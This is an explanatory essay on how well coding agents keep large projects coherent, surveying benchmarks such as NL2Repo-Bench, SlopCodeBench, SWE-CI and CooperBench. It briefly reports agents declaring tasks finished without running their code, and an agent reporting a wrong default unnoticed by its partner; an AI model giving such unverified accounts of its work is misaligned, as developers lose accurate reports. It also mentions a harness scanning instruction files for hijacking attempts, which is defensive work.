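Coding agents have an advantage here because their work is on disk, although a repository preserves decisions much better than the reasons for them. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) took successful runs, compacted the record partway through and tested whether the agent could still finish. Coding agents could draw on the progress stored in the repository, while agents doing research had most of their evidence only in the context window.

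Suppose the agent is adding automatic repairs to the code-search tool in its fourth stage. It first uses Python's built-in parser, changes the resulting tree and writes it back out as code. It notices that the comments have disappeared, because that parser discards them. It switches to an external library that keeps every character, and the repairs work. The harness then compacts the record to a summary: "Stage four finished. Repairs use the external parser. All tests pass."

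Later, somebody asks the agent to remove external libraries that the tool doesn't need. The agent sees that the tool uses one to parse Python and knows that Python already has a parser, so it switches to the built-in one. If none of the tests has a comment inside the code to be repaired, they all pass, and the tool starts deleting its users' comments. The agent makes this mistake because the reason for choosing the library was only in the part of the record that the summary replaced. A one-line comment giving that reason beside the library's name would have prevented it.

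OpenAI acknowledges in its announcement that each compaction can leave out why a fix failed or how a component behaves. GPT-6 Astra can therefore keep notes across context windows in Codex and search the earlier windows, including tool outputs that its notes don't mention. With this feature, the agent in the example could recover the reason for the external parser, but before making the swap it would still have to suspect that there was a reason.

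### Instruction files, plans and notes

Developers can write down what they don't want an agent to forget. Many repositories contain an instruction file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, with the commands for running tests, the team's conventions and a description of the architecture. *Agent READMEs* (2025) describes these files as persistent long-term memory, which saves developers from explaining the same rules in every session. The files vary a lot, and one bioinformatics library's has only 21 lines.

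An instruction file helps only if the harness loads it. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven agent systems, found that they load these files differently. OpenCode and Mistral Vibe load a subfolder's instructions only when the agent reads a file in that folder or below it. This saves space, but an agent that doesn't open the payments folder won't see the rules for payments, even if its change affects payments. Hermes uses the first kind of instruction file it finds and blocks the whole file if a scan detects signs of an attempt to hijack the agent.

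Files also go out of date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends maintaining them like configuration, and gives examples from its author's own systems. In one file, the stated number of rules didn't match the actual number, and another file contained three inconsistent counts. An agent that trusts an outdated file may be worse off than one that has to read the code.

Plans record what the agent still has to do. In the study by Ding and colleagues, models that used a task-tracking tool more tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.71. But the correlation covers only nine models, and better models may simply plan more. A plan item like "add the Java parser" also doesn't explain why the parsers are separate, unless the agent writes that down too.

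Agents can keep their own notes from one session to the next. Anthropic had models play *Slay the Spire*, a card game, with and without files for saving notes. The files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as Claude Opus 4.8's, so the value of notes seems to depend heavily on the model using them. A card game gives quick feedback on whether a note was useful, but a note about a software design may not matter until somebody changes that part of the program months later.

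### Reports from sub-agents

An agent can also delegate reading to sub-agents. Each has its own context window and returns a short report, so the lead agent doesn't have to read the files itself. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a model that can coordinate hundreds or even more than a thousand sub-agents.

With sub-agents, a million-line project comes within reach. If each one reads 10,000 lines, or about 100,000 tokens, a hundred can cover the whole project. If each report is 1,000 tokens long, the lead agent receives 100,000 tokens, which fits easily but is only 1% of the code. Every sub-agent has to choose that 1% without having seen the other 99 parts. One may leave out that its module rounds prices down, and another that its module rounds them up, because neither fact looks important alone. The lead agent could send a sub-agent back to ask about rounding, but it first needs a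 reason to ask. (Large teams go further and split the memory of a project between planners and workers.)

### Building a library from a document

*NL2Repo-Bench* tests whether an agent can keep a whole program consistent while writing it. The agent gets an empty folder and a document averaging 18,800 tokens, and has to build a working Python library without further help. Ding and colleagues wrote the documents from 104 existing libraries. They tested each agent's version with the original library's tests, which the agent had not seen. A model's score is the average share of these tests that its libraries passed.

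| Model | All tasks | Up to 1,500 lines | 1,500–4,000 lines | 4,000 lines or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, in Claude Code | 40.2% | 51.8% | 44.5% | 25.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 34.2% | 44.9% | 40.9% | 16.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.6% | 43.1% | 29.1% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 21.7% | 38.4% | 20.7% | 9.6% |
| Qwen3-Thinking | 13.8% | 25.0% | 11.3% | 6.5% |

No model passed all the tests for more than five of the 104 libraries. Changing the harness made little difference, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 scoring between 39.2% and 40.2% across three harnesses. Newer models do only slightly better in the results published so far. As of June 2026, Qwen3.7 Max ranks first of the seven models on LLM Stats with 47.2%, followed by GLM-5.1 with 42.7%.

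Ding and colleagues attribute many of the failures to a loss of global coherence. Often one file imported something that another file did not provide, or the agent left out a file that Python needs to treat a folder as a package. The library could then fail to load even if the code in each file was correct. This happened even though the document listed the original library's files, which decided much of the architecture in advance.

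Other agents stopped too early. Qwen3-Thinking declared the work finished in fewer than 100 turns on 49% of tasks. Ding and colleagues suspect that it relied on its own reasoning that the code was right instead of running it. On 84.5% of tasks, GPT-5 never declared the work finished, and it often paused to ask whether it should go on when nobody was there to answer. Those pauses would be harmless, or even welcome, with a developer present, so GPT-5's low score partly reflects the rules of the test.

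The researchers credit Claude's lead partly to its one-million-token window, but their figures weaken this explanation. They put the generated code at 10,000 to 50,000 tokens and the average conversation at about 90,000. Adding the document brings the total to 120,000 to 160,000 tokens, which would fit into the 256,000-token windows of many of the weaker models. DeepSeek-V3.2, with a 128,000-token window, also beat several models with larger windows.

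### Measuring coherence and memory

Two related benchmarks try to measure an agent's grasp of a project directly. *LoCoBench* (2025) contains 8,000 tasks based on 1,000 artificial projects, which average 14,559 lines. One of its 17 measures is an Architectural Coherence Score. For each design pattern in the code, such as a strict separation between screens and data, it takes the pattern's importance w, how well the code follows it α, and its complexity κ, which is at least 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the score is:

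ACS = average of w × α / κ over all patterns

This rewards code for following its own patterns, but it can also lower a program's score for needing a more complicated design. A program that perfectly follows a pattern of complexity 2 gets half the score of one that perfectly follows an equally important pattern of complexity 1.

*LoCoBench-Agent* turns the same tasks into sessions of up to 50 turns. Qiu and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models scored between 0.93 and 0.98 out of 1 for consistency across files. Naming and imports each count for 40% of that score and style for 20%, so an agent can score high by following local conventions even if it puts a new feature in the wrong part of the program.

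All six models scored between 0.32 and 0.37 on the benchmark's "multi-session memory retention" metric, which measures how accurately the agent refers to variables, functions and files from earlier turns and whether it stays on topic. Models with 128,000-token windows did better than those with million-token windows. Qiu and colleagues conclude that good summaries matter more than a large window. That conclusion is tentative because the comparison covers only six models, which differ in many other ways.

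The models' overall understanding scores stayed between 0.71 and 0.75 across project sizes. This is weak evidence against context rot, because the agents searched for files and compacted their records, so a larger project didn't necessarily mean a longer prompt. The overall score also doesn't measure whether the finished program works. Its "execution success" component counts how many kinds of tools the agent used and how many of its tool calls ran without error.

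### Whether instruction files help

Controlled tests of instruction files have found little or no benefit. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) gave agents 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. Each agent tried every task with the developers' file, with a model-generated file, and with no file. The researchers also tested generated files on 300 tasks from better-known projects. The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 mini and Qwen3-30B-Coder.

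The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, while generated files lowered it by 0.5% on one set of tasks and 2% on the other. All three differences could easily be due to chance, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. Generated files also raised costs by 20–23%. The agents followed the instructions, which led them to explore and test more. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out generated files and limiting handwritten ones to requirements the agent would not find elsewhere, such as unusual conventions.

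*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) compared agents given no context file, the full file in every prompt, or a set of files to consult when they chose. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53–56% of its runs across the three conditions, and GPT-5.5 passed 53–59%, doing best without any file. The study had only 17 tasks, so it had a 57% chance of detecting an improvement of 30 percentage points.

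Khatri also looked at runs that narrowly failed. In one, the program had to renew a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. He attributed such failures to a lack of skill rather than a lack of knowledge about the repository. In one repository, however, the instruction file warned that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. With that warning in every prompt, Claude ran the full suite an average of 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. Khatri cites a study by Lulla and colleagues, who found that instruction files reduced running time and output.

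Both evaluations count a run as a success if the code passes its tests, but teams write instruction files partly to cover things that tests don't check, such as which library to avoid or where new code belongs. The tasks were also small. In the repositories Gloaguen and colleagues chose, the developers' own solutions changed about 119 lines on average. The results give good reason to doubt that a general description of the repository helps an agent fix a bug, but they don't show whether recording the reason for a decision would stop an agent from undoing it six months later.

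### Telling a memory limit from other failures

When the agent in the code-search example replaces the parser, the reason for the old one may be missing from its context window, or it may be there but not affect what the agent does. The agent may also take the reason into account and still write a repair that deletes comments.

Researchers could separate these cases by repeating the same step with different prompts. If the agent fails without the reason but succeeds once someone restores the reason to the long record, memory was the limit, and better notes or search would help. If the agent succeeds only when the reason is next to the request in a short prompt, it had failed to use its memory. If it fails even with the short prompt, it lacks the skill. *LOCA-bench* (2026) uses part of this method, keeping the task the same while increasing the amount of information in the agent's environment.

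The evidence suggests that all of these failures occur. When Ding and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the original tests, its score rose from 40.2% to 59.4%, and it completed 18 libraries instead of three. Missing information was therefore part of the problem, though tests also let an agent check its work. On libraries of 4,000 lines or more, it still scored only 35.6%.

*ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on tasks that required a chain of repairs that depended on one another. Prompts grew longer until the chain reached about four repairs and then changed little, but success kept falling as chains got longer. Longer chains were also harder among runs with similar prompt lengths, so combining the repairs was difficult in itself.

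*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reached a similar result on business decisions instead of code. Success fell faster as the number of steps grew when the researchers shortened the agent's record of its work to save space, but not when they padded it with extra text. Each doubling in steps cut the odds of success by about 36% with the normal record, 50% with the shortened one, and 33% with the padded one. The difference between the normal and padded records was not significant.

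## How early design choices burden later changes

An agent with a perfect memory of a project would still have to build on its existing code. If an earlier session wrote that code for a narrower purpose, each new requirement may take more work than it would have with a better structure. Most coding benchmarks, like METR's tasks, end too early to measure this extra work. Since late 2025, researchers have built several that run long enough to measure it.

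### Agents that extend their own code

The search tool that grows in five stages is one of 36 problems in SlopCodeBench. Orlanski and colleagues divided the problems into 196 checkpoints, with three to eight per problem. The agent starts with an empty folder and carries its code forward to each new checkpoint. Other problems include a password manager, a program that marks spreadsheets and a route planner for the computer game *EVE Online*.

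The specifications describe only what a program must do when someone runs it or sends it a request, so the agent must choose the architecture. The agent never sees the tests or their results. Orlanski and colleagues consider both rules essential, since a test that calls a particular function would reveal part of a design. They also never replace the agent's code with a reference solution between checkpoints, because the agent would then no longer have to build on its own earlier choices.

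The benchmark has three scores. The strict score counts a checkpoint as solved only if the program passes every test for that checkpoint and all earlier ones. The isolated score leaves out the earlier tests. The core score requires only the tests for behaviour that the specification states or shows explicitly. All three are lower than they would be on typical programming work, because Orlanski and colleagues dropped any problem that leading agents could solve in one go.

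### Measuring erosion and verbosity

Tests can't detect a program that works but is getting harder to change, so Orlanski and colleagues also measure the code itself. Their main measure, structural erosion, starts from cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a function. A function without branches has a complexity of 1, and each "if" or loop adds one. Every function then gets a mass, which depends mostly on its complexity and less on its length:

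mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the total mass that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and three functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200, and each small one has a mass of 4 × √25 = 20. Erosion is therefore 200 / 260, or about 0.77. If the agent splits the large function into five, each with a complexity of 5 or less, erosion drops to zero, even though the program's decision logic is unchanged.

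The split may or may not make the program easier to change. Parnas's step-by-step design for his index program would have no erosion if its functions were simple, no matter how many modules a change in storage affected. Erosion measures whether complexity is concentrated in a few places, which is only one way a design can go wrong.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated:

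verbosity = lines flagged as wasteful or duplicated / all lines

Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for spotting wasteful code, drawing on agents' output, standard advice and complaints on social media. Their verbosity score is the share of a program's lines that break a rule or are duplicated, with each line counted only once. A 1,000-line program with 300 wasteful lines and 150 duplicated ones, including 50 that are both, has a verbosity of 0.40.

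### How the code changed

None of the fifteen models solved any problem from start to finish. GPT-5.5 had the best strict score, 14.8%, or 29 of the 196 checkpoints. Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. The average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7 over the course of a problem.

In Claude Opus 4.7's solution to one problem, a command-line program that manages computing resources, the main function grew from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92 by the eighth and last checkpoint. The agent first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, but by the end it had replaced that tool with its own loop. The loop had two nearly identical branches for each of seven options, such as one for "--role admin" and one for "--role=admin". Because the agent never wrote a shared helper, changing how the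 program reads options means editing fourteen branches.

To see whether people's code does the same, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 Python repositories, using up to 30 commits (saved changes) from each.

| | Agents' code | Human repositories |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Rise in erosion per step | 0.026 | 0.005 |
| Rise in verbosity per step | 0.014 | 0.002 |
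| Erosion went up in | 77% of runs | 53% of repositories |

The difference in levels is large, even when agents are compared with less popular projects. Repositories with fewer than 100 GitHub stars, a rough sign of popularity, averaged 0.33 for erosion, slightly less than the most popular ones. The difference in speed is harder to interpret because a step is a whole new feature for the agents but the gap between two sampled commits for the repositories. That gap might contain anything from a corrected typo to a year's work.

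Nobody asked people to write the same 36 programs, so the benchmark has no human score and no record of how long a person would need. A hurried programmer who had to meet one specification at a time, without knowing what came next, might also end up with a 240-line main function.

### Asking for better code

The agents may also have written poor code because nobody asked them to write good code. The standard prompt told them to solve the specification completely and added, "That is all you need to do." Orlanski and colleagues therefore tried two other prompts on three OpenAI models. An "anti-slop" prompt told agents to avoid oversized functions, heavy nesting and needless checks, and a "plan-first" prompt told them to plan before coding and tidy the code afterwards.

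Both prompts made the code cleaner from the start. With the anti-slop prompt, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21 and its verbosity from 0.32 to 0.21. But the code generally kept getting worse from checkpoint to checkpoint at about the same rate as before. Only GPT-5.4's code improved as the work went on, and only with the anti-slop prompt.

The cleaner code didn't pass more tests. GPT-5.5's strict score fell from 14.8% to 9.2% with the anti-slop prompt and to 8.2% with the plan-first prompt. The cost per checkpoint rose by about 12% on average across the models. If tidy code makes later changes easier, the benefit was either too small to show up within eight checkpoints or offset by the effort of tidying.

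The wording of the anti-slop prompt may explain some of the continuing decay. From the second checkpoint on, its instructions were to focus only on adding the new features, which could easily discourage agents from reorganising old code. But the code also got worse with the plan-first prompt, whose instructions included reorganisation at every checkpoint.

### Newer models

In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench* page listed 34 runs, including runs by several models released after the paper. These are some of the best runs, with Claude Opus 4.7 included for comparison. The effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it acts.

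| Model | Effort | Strict | Isolated | Core | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Very high | 16.3% | 31.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Medium | 14.8% | 29.1% | 66.3% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | High | 14.8% | 28.1% | 66.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Medium | 14.3% | 29.6% | 74.0% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Very high | 14.3% | 32.1% | 70.9% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
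| Claude Fable 5.1 | Very high | 13.3% | 27.6% | 72.4% | 0.47 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Very high | 12.8% | 27.6% | 71.9% | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | High | 8.2% | 20.9% | 65.8% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 32 checkpoints in its best strict result, three more than GPT-5.5. That is very little progress compared with the same models' gains on other coding benchmarks. But the list doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4, Kimi K3.1 Pro or Qwen 4, so it doesn't show what the strongest models of December 2026 can do.

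Erosion has not fallen consistently. Anthropic's newer models write less eroded code than Opus 4.7 did, especially at very high effort, but GPT-6 Astra's code is more eroded than GPT-5.5's. Verbosity has improved more. GPT-6 Astra's verbosity score of 0.16 at very high effort is below the average for the human repositories, so the newest models may have stopped padding their code without learning to divide it up.

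Higher effort settings are associated with less erosion but cost more. Opus 5.5 cost $4.17 per checkpoint at very high effort and $0.99 at medium, and its strict solve rate was slightly lower at the higher setting. The decimal scores make comparisons between models look more certain than they are, because the leaderboard doesn't label the prompts. The lowest erosion score listed, 0.28 for GPT-5.4, comes from a run whose figures match those of the anti-slop run in the paper.

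### Whether bad structure causes the failures

Agents on SlopCodeBench failed most checkpoints even when they had no earlier code to extend, so the results don't establish that earlier code causes the failures at later checkpoints. At the first checkpoint of a problem, the average core score was 64.6%, but the isolated score, which requires passing all the tests, was only about 26%. At the last checkpoint, the core score was 35.5% and the isolated score was about 7%.

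Either a growing burden of bad code or harder specifications at the end of a problem could explain the drop from 26% to 7%. The benchmark has no run in which an agent faces the last checkpoint with well-designed code, which would help separate the two explanations. Under the strict score, one missed detail at the first checkpoint can also fail every later checkpoint, however good the design is, because old tests carry over and the agent never learns the results.

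Erosion itself barely predicted failure. Its correlation with passing the next checkpoint was −0.018, where 0 means no relationship and −1 means that more erosion always went with fewer passes. Its correlation with the cost of the next checkpoint was 0.167, so it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in cost. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.212 and 0.502, perhaps partly because programs are longest at the late checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues tried eight other versions of the erosion formula and got similar results.

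A better test gives agents the same change to make to two versions of the same code. Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* with 1,377 tasks from four existing benchmarks. Each task came with a request, such as a bug report, and the tests that a correct solution must pass. The researchers emptied the functions that a person had changed to solve the task, keeping their names and inputs, and had an agent fill them in again. If the restored code passed the old tests, the agent worked on the original request twice, once with its own restored code and once with the code that people had written.

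The table shows how many percentage points the success rate changed when the agent built on its own code instead of human code.

| Source of the tasks | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | GLM-4.7 | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −5.1 | −1.0 | −3.0 | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | −3.1 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | −7.7 | +0.8 | −13.1 | −6.9 |
| FeatBench | +6.2 | −12.5 | −6.2 | 0.0 |

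The FeatBench row covers only 16 tasks, so 6.2 points there equals one task. Each agent also made only one attempt per version, so results can differ by chance. But chance should favour neither version, and in the 454 cases where an agent succeeded with only one version, it was the human code 64.3% of the time.

The complexity and length of the earlier code did not explain the difference, which fits how poorly erosion predicted failure on SlopCodeBench. But the human version was more likely to win when the agent's later change added more lines to its own version than to the human one. The best predictor in the earlier code was a change in how it checked inputs or handled errors. For example, where the original function stopped with an error because a value was missing, the agent's version might silently continue with an empty value. With such changes, the odds that only the human version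 would succeed were 1.83 times as high. These changes still left much of the difference unexplained, since a language model acting as judge linked them to the failing test in only about a fifth of the cases it examined.

The later tests may have made the agents' code look harder to maintain than it was, because people wrote them for the human version of the code, including behaviour that no earlier test had checked. An agent that restored the function in a different but reasonable way could fail those tests even if its design was sound. Patel and colleagues also kept the functions' names and inputs, so the agents had little chance to make an architectural mistake. The experiment is good evidence that agents have more trouble building on their own code, but the trouble it found lies in small differences in behaviour.

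### Adding to established projects

Most professional programming happens in existing projects, where people have already made the early design choices. *SWE-EVO* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2025) tests how well agents can take such a project from one release to the next. The agent gets the code, the next release's notes, which list its fixes and new features, and any discussions the notes link to. The 48 tasks come from seven Python projects. On average, the real release changed 610 lines in 21 files, and 874 tests check the agent's version.

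GPT-5.2 solved 22.9% of these tasks, compared with 72.8% on SWE-bench Verified, where each task is a single bug report or request. Le and colleagues name GPT-5.4's 25% as the best result, but their table lists GLM-4.7 at 39.6% with the SWE-agent harness and 4.2% with another harness, OpenHands. Such a large difference between harnesses is hard to blame on the design of the projects. With only 48 tasks, a score of 25% also has a confidence interval from 15% to 39%.

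Much of the difficulty in SWE-EVO seems to come from bundling many changes together. The tasks that no model solved combined about 15 pull requests on average, and the easiest ones fewer than two. A language model classified most of GPT-5's failures as misreadings of the release notes. SWE-EVO is less informative about regressions. A task counts as solved only if every old test still passes, but the percentages Le and colleagues report for old and new tests add up to 100 or nearly so for many models, so they are hard to interpret as separate failure rates.

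*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured regressions over a longer period. Each of its 100 tasks starts from an old version of a real project and aims for a version that is, on average, 233 days and 71 commits later. One agent, the architect, looks at the tests that the code doesn't yet pass and writes up to five requirements. Another, the programmer, changes the code to meet them. The cycle can repeat 20 times, so the programmer has to build on its earlier changes.

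To reward changes that hold up, Chen and colleagues score the code after every cycle. The score a is the share of the missing tests that the code has gained since the start, and it is negative if the code passes fewer tests than it did originally. They then take a weighted average over all N cycles:

EvoScore = (γ¹a₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺaₙ) / (γ¹ + γ² + … + γᴺ), where aₙ is the score after the last cycle

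When γ is 1, this is the ordinary average, and a larger γ gives later cycles more weight. An agent that scores 0.5 in each of three cycles and another that scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 both average 0.5. If γ is 2, the steady agent still gets 0.5 but the improving one gets 0.63.

Most of the 20 models got through fewer than a quarter of the tasks without breaking something that had worked. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, managed more than half. But an agent that causes a regression in only about one cycle in fifteen will, over 20 cycles, avoid regressions in just a quarter of its tasks. Chen and colleagues also forbade the programmer to run tests. Developers normally let agents run them, which gives the agents a chance to repair the damage. In *LongCLI-Bench*, agents broke something in up to three tasks out of ten, which may be closer to ordinary use.

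Regressions became more common over successive cycles for only 12 of the 20 models, which is weak evidence that agents slowly ruin the code. Even for those 12, Chen and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that the easy requirements come first and agents resort to trial and error on the hard ones that remain.

### Long series of requests

Customers often change a requirement that the program already meets. *EvoCode-Bench* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes such changes in 26 tasks of 5 to 15 rounds each. Every task has at least one correction and one new requirement that conflicts with an old one. The agent keeps the same workspace and conversation throughout, and the tests after each round cover all the requirements that still apply. An attempt ends at the first failed round.

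Shen and colleagues also ran every round separately, starting from a correct solution to the earlier rounds. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.7% of rounds this way. When it had to continue from its own work, it earned 54.0% of the credit, even though a round counted if any of four attempts got that far. GPT-5.5 scored 74.4% and 52.4% in the same two settings. At least one of Opus 4.7's attempts reached the end in 11 of the 26 tasks.

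The gap of about 22 points could come entirely from stopping at the first failure, rather than from the agent having to build on its own code. Suppose an agent has a 76.7% chance of passing each round, whatever it did before, and a task has nine rounds. A single attempt would then receive about 33% of the credit on average, and the best of four independent attempts about 69%. Opus 4.7's 54% lies between the two, as expected if the agent fails some rounds on every attempt.

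Claude Opus 4.6's results are better evidence that something else is involved. It had the highest score on separate rounds, 78.9%, but scored only 44.0% when it had to continue from its own work. By the same arithmetic, it should have done at least as well as Opus 4.7. Its code may have been harder to extend, or it may have handled a long conversation less well. The sample of 26 tasks is also too small to rule out chance.

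*StaminaBench* (Sobal, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the series to 100 requests. Agents wrote a small web server that stores and returns records, such as users and orders. Each request then specified five changes, such as a new field, a different name or a link between two kinds of record. A program generated the requests and the tests, and the code grew to as much as 6,000 lines.

Without any test results, the best of seven open-weight models, GLM-5, completed an average of 6.2 requests before its first failure. It completed 57 when it could see exactly which checks had failed and try again twice, but only 10.7 when it learned only that something had failed. The leading closed models were too expensive to include.

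Early design mistakes can't explain most of this. The code GLM-5 had written by the sixth request was evidently good enough to support another fifty, as long as somebody pointed out the errors. Many of the first failures came from not checking data properly, such as accepting an empty value where the instructions forbade it, much like the changes Patel and colleagues found. The instructions were in the agent's folder the whole time, and Sobal and colleagues suspect that agents paid less attention to them as the conversation grew.

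The requests in *StaminaBench* also rarely require changes to the architecture. A server with forty kinds of record needs more code than one with three, but it can keep the same structure. The third stage of the search tool, however, requires an entirely different way of reading files. A failed test would show only that a match was missing, and the agent would still have to realise that no patch to its old function could find it. Detailed test results help agents keep going through many similar changes, but that is weaker evidence of how they would cope with a change that the original design can't accommodate.

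### Designing code for others to use

A library is code that other programs use, so its designer has to guess what unknown users will need. Mistakes are hard to fix once those programs depend on it. *LibraryDesignBench* measures how well agents design libraries that other agents can use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark with a pass rate of 48.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 47.5% and GPT-6 Astra with 45.1%.

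These models score far higher on this benchmark than on the strict score of SlopCodeBench, though the two percentages measure different things. A failure can also come from either a confusing library or an agent that misused a clear one. The benchmark avoids the main weakness of erosion as a measure, because its assessment of a design is based on what somebody else can do with it.

### Whether training is to blame

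One proposed cause is the way companies train coding models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes whatever earned a reward more likely. Coding suits this method because tests can decide the reward automatically. But at stage one, the search tool written as a single function would earn the same reward as the one with separate parts. The exercise ends before anybody asks for JavaScript, so the reward doesn't reflect how much harder the single function is to change later.

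When Chen and colleagues gave later cycles more weight in the EvoScore, models from the same company tended to move together in the ranking. Models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Chen and colleagues conjecture that the companies train their models differently. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The researchers didn't compare training methods, and models from one company also share much of their data and design, which could also explain the pattern.

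Chen and colleagues also compared the agents' finished code with the human version. Fifteen of the 20 models did better than people on surface style, such as naming and line length. All 20 did worse on a standard maintainability index, which takes complexity into account, and all made smaller changes than people had. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models do only the minimum needed to satisfy the immediate request. But the researchers had told the programmer agent to make only necessary changes, and the human version includes everything the project's developers did over several months, whether or not a test required it.

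In SlopCodeBench, a few lines of instruction in the prompt cut GPT-5.5's erosion by more than half without any new training, so the model could already write less concentrated code but did not do so by default. Training that rewarded passing tests would produce that default, and so would following a prompt that says passing is all that matters.

None of these studies trained a model. Researchers could settle the question by training two copies of a model on the same tasks. They would reward both copies for passing the current tests, and reward one of them also for how easily a second agent could extend its code. The researchers would have to choose the extensions, and that copy would learn to prepare for the kinds of change they had thought of.

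## What goes wrong when agents divide the work

Developers often split a project among several agents working in parallel, either to save time or because the project does not fit into one context window. This adds work that a single agent would not have. For the parts to work together, someone must set the boundaries between them, define what they pass to one another, and combine the results. Each agent also sees only some of the project, and the others may be changing code that it relies on.

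### How the links multiply

If every agent has to agree with every other, a team of n agents contains this many pairs:

pairs = n × (n − 1) / 2

Ten agents form 45 pairs that might need to coordinate, and a hundred form 4,950. Brooks used the same count in *The Mythical Man-Month* to help explain why adding people to a late project makes it later. The count is an upper limit, because many parts of a well-divided program don't depend on one another. Parnas's modules reduce the number of pairs that need to coordinate by hiding decisions that would otherwise affect everyone.

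A hierarchy also needs fewer links. Every agent except the one at the top reports to exactly one other, so a hundred agents need only 99 links. But information has to pass through more agents. Suppose a lead directs nine managers, and each manager directs ten workers. A fact that one worker discovers reaches a worker in another group only through its own manager, the lead and the other manager. If each of those three passes on 90% of the details it receives, about 73% reach the other worker.

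### Two agents and one parser

By its fourth stage, the code-search tool can repair the code it finds. Suppose the parser for each language records where every expression starts and ends, and a shared repair function replaces the text between those positions. So far, all the parsers count positions in characters. In the fifth stage, one agent adds Go and another adds Java, each working in its own copy of the project.

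The Go agent picks a parsing library that counts in bytes, the units in which computers store text. It changes the repair function to work in bytes and adjusts the older parsers to match. The Java agent writes a parser that counts in characters, as the repair function in its copy of the code still requires. Each agent runs all its tests, and they pass. The two changes touch different lines, so Git, the program most teams use to combine changes, merges them without reporting a conflict.

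The merged tool has a repair function that expects positions counted in bytes, but its Java parser counts them in characters. A plain English letter takes one byte, so most Java files are still repaired correctly. But the letter é takes two bytes in the usual encoding. If a comment near the top of a file contains one é, every later repair starts one byte too early and damages the code.

A single agent adding both languages would probably have avoided this, because it would have known about its new repair function when it wrote the Java parser. Neither of the two agents had any reason to question the point they needed to agree on.

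### Pairs against a single agent

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse agents perform when they split a job. Each of its 652 tasks pairs two features for the same version of a real library, such as the template engine Jinja. The features are small, averaging about 52 changed lines. The researchers wrote joint solutions to make sure the features could coexist, but the separate reference solutions conflict in 77% of tasks.

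Each agent in a pair gets one feature and its own copy of the code. The agents can message each other at any time, but they can't see each other's feature descriptions or edits. A program then merges their work, and a small language model resolves trivial conflicts. The pair succeeds only if the merged code passes the tests for both features. For comparison, a single agent implements both features.

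| Model | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, pairs of agents completed 46% fewer tasks, though the average loss reported in the paper's abstract is 30%. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty.

Larger teams did even worse. On 46 tasks that were evidently easier than most, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some of that drop is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If that were the only cause, and every feature were equally hard, success would have fallen to about 57% with three agents and 47% with four. The steeper drop suggests that the growing number of pairs of agents also does harm, although the sample is small.

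### Messages, promises and expectations

Letting agents message each other made almost no difference to how often they succeeded. Pairs of GPT-5 agents completed 27.9% of tasks whether or not they could send messages, even though agents spent up to a fifth of their steps communicating. The messages did reduce merge conflicts. Pairs that shared a plan in the first turn had conflicts in 29.4% of cases, compared with 51.5% for the rest.

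Khatua and colleagues explain that the agents agreed on where to edit but not on what the code should do. In one task, each agent had to add an option to Jinja's function for grouping items. They exchanged ten messages, totaling more than 3,000 words, mostly about line numbers. One of the options decided whether "CA" and "ca" count as the same value. The agents never settled its default, and one reported the wrong default without the other noticing.

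The prompt may have encouraged this. It included instructions to specify exact line ranges and repeated warnings about merge conflicts, but no instruction to agree on defaults or the meaning of shared data.

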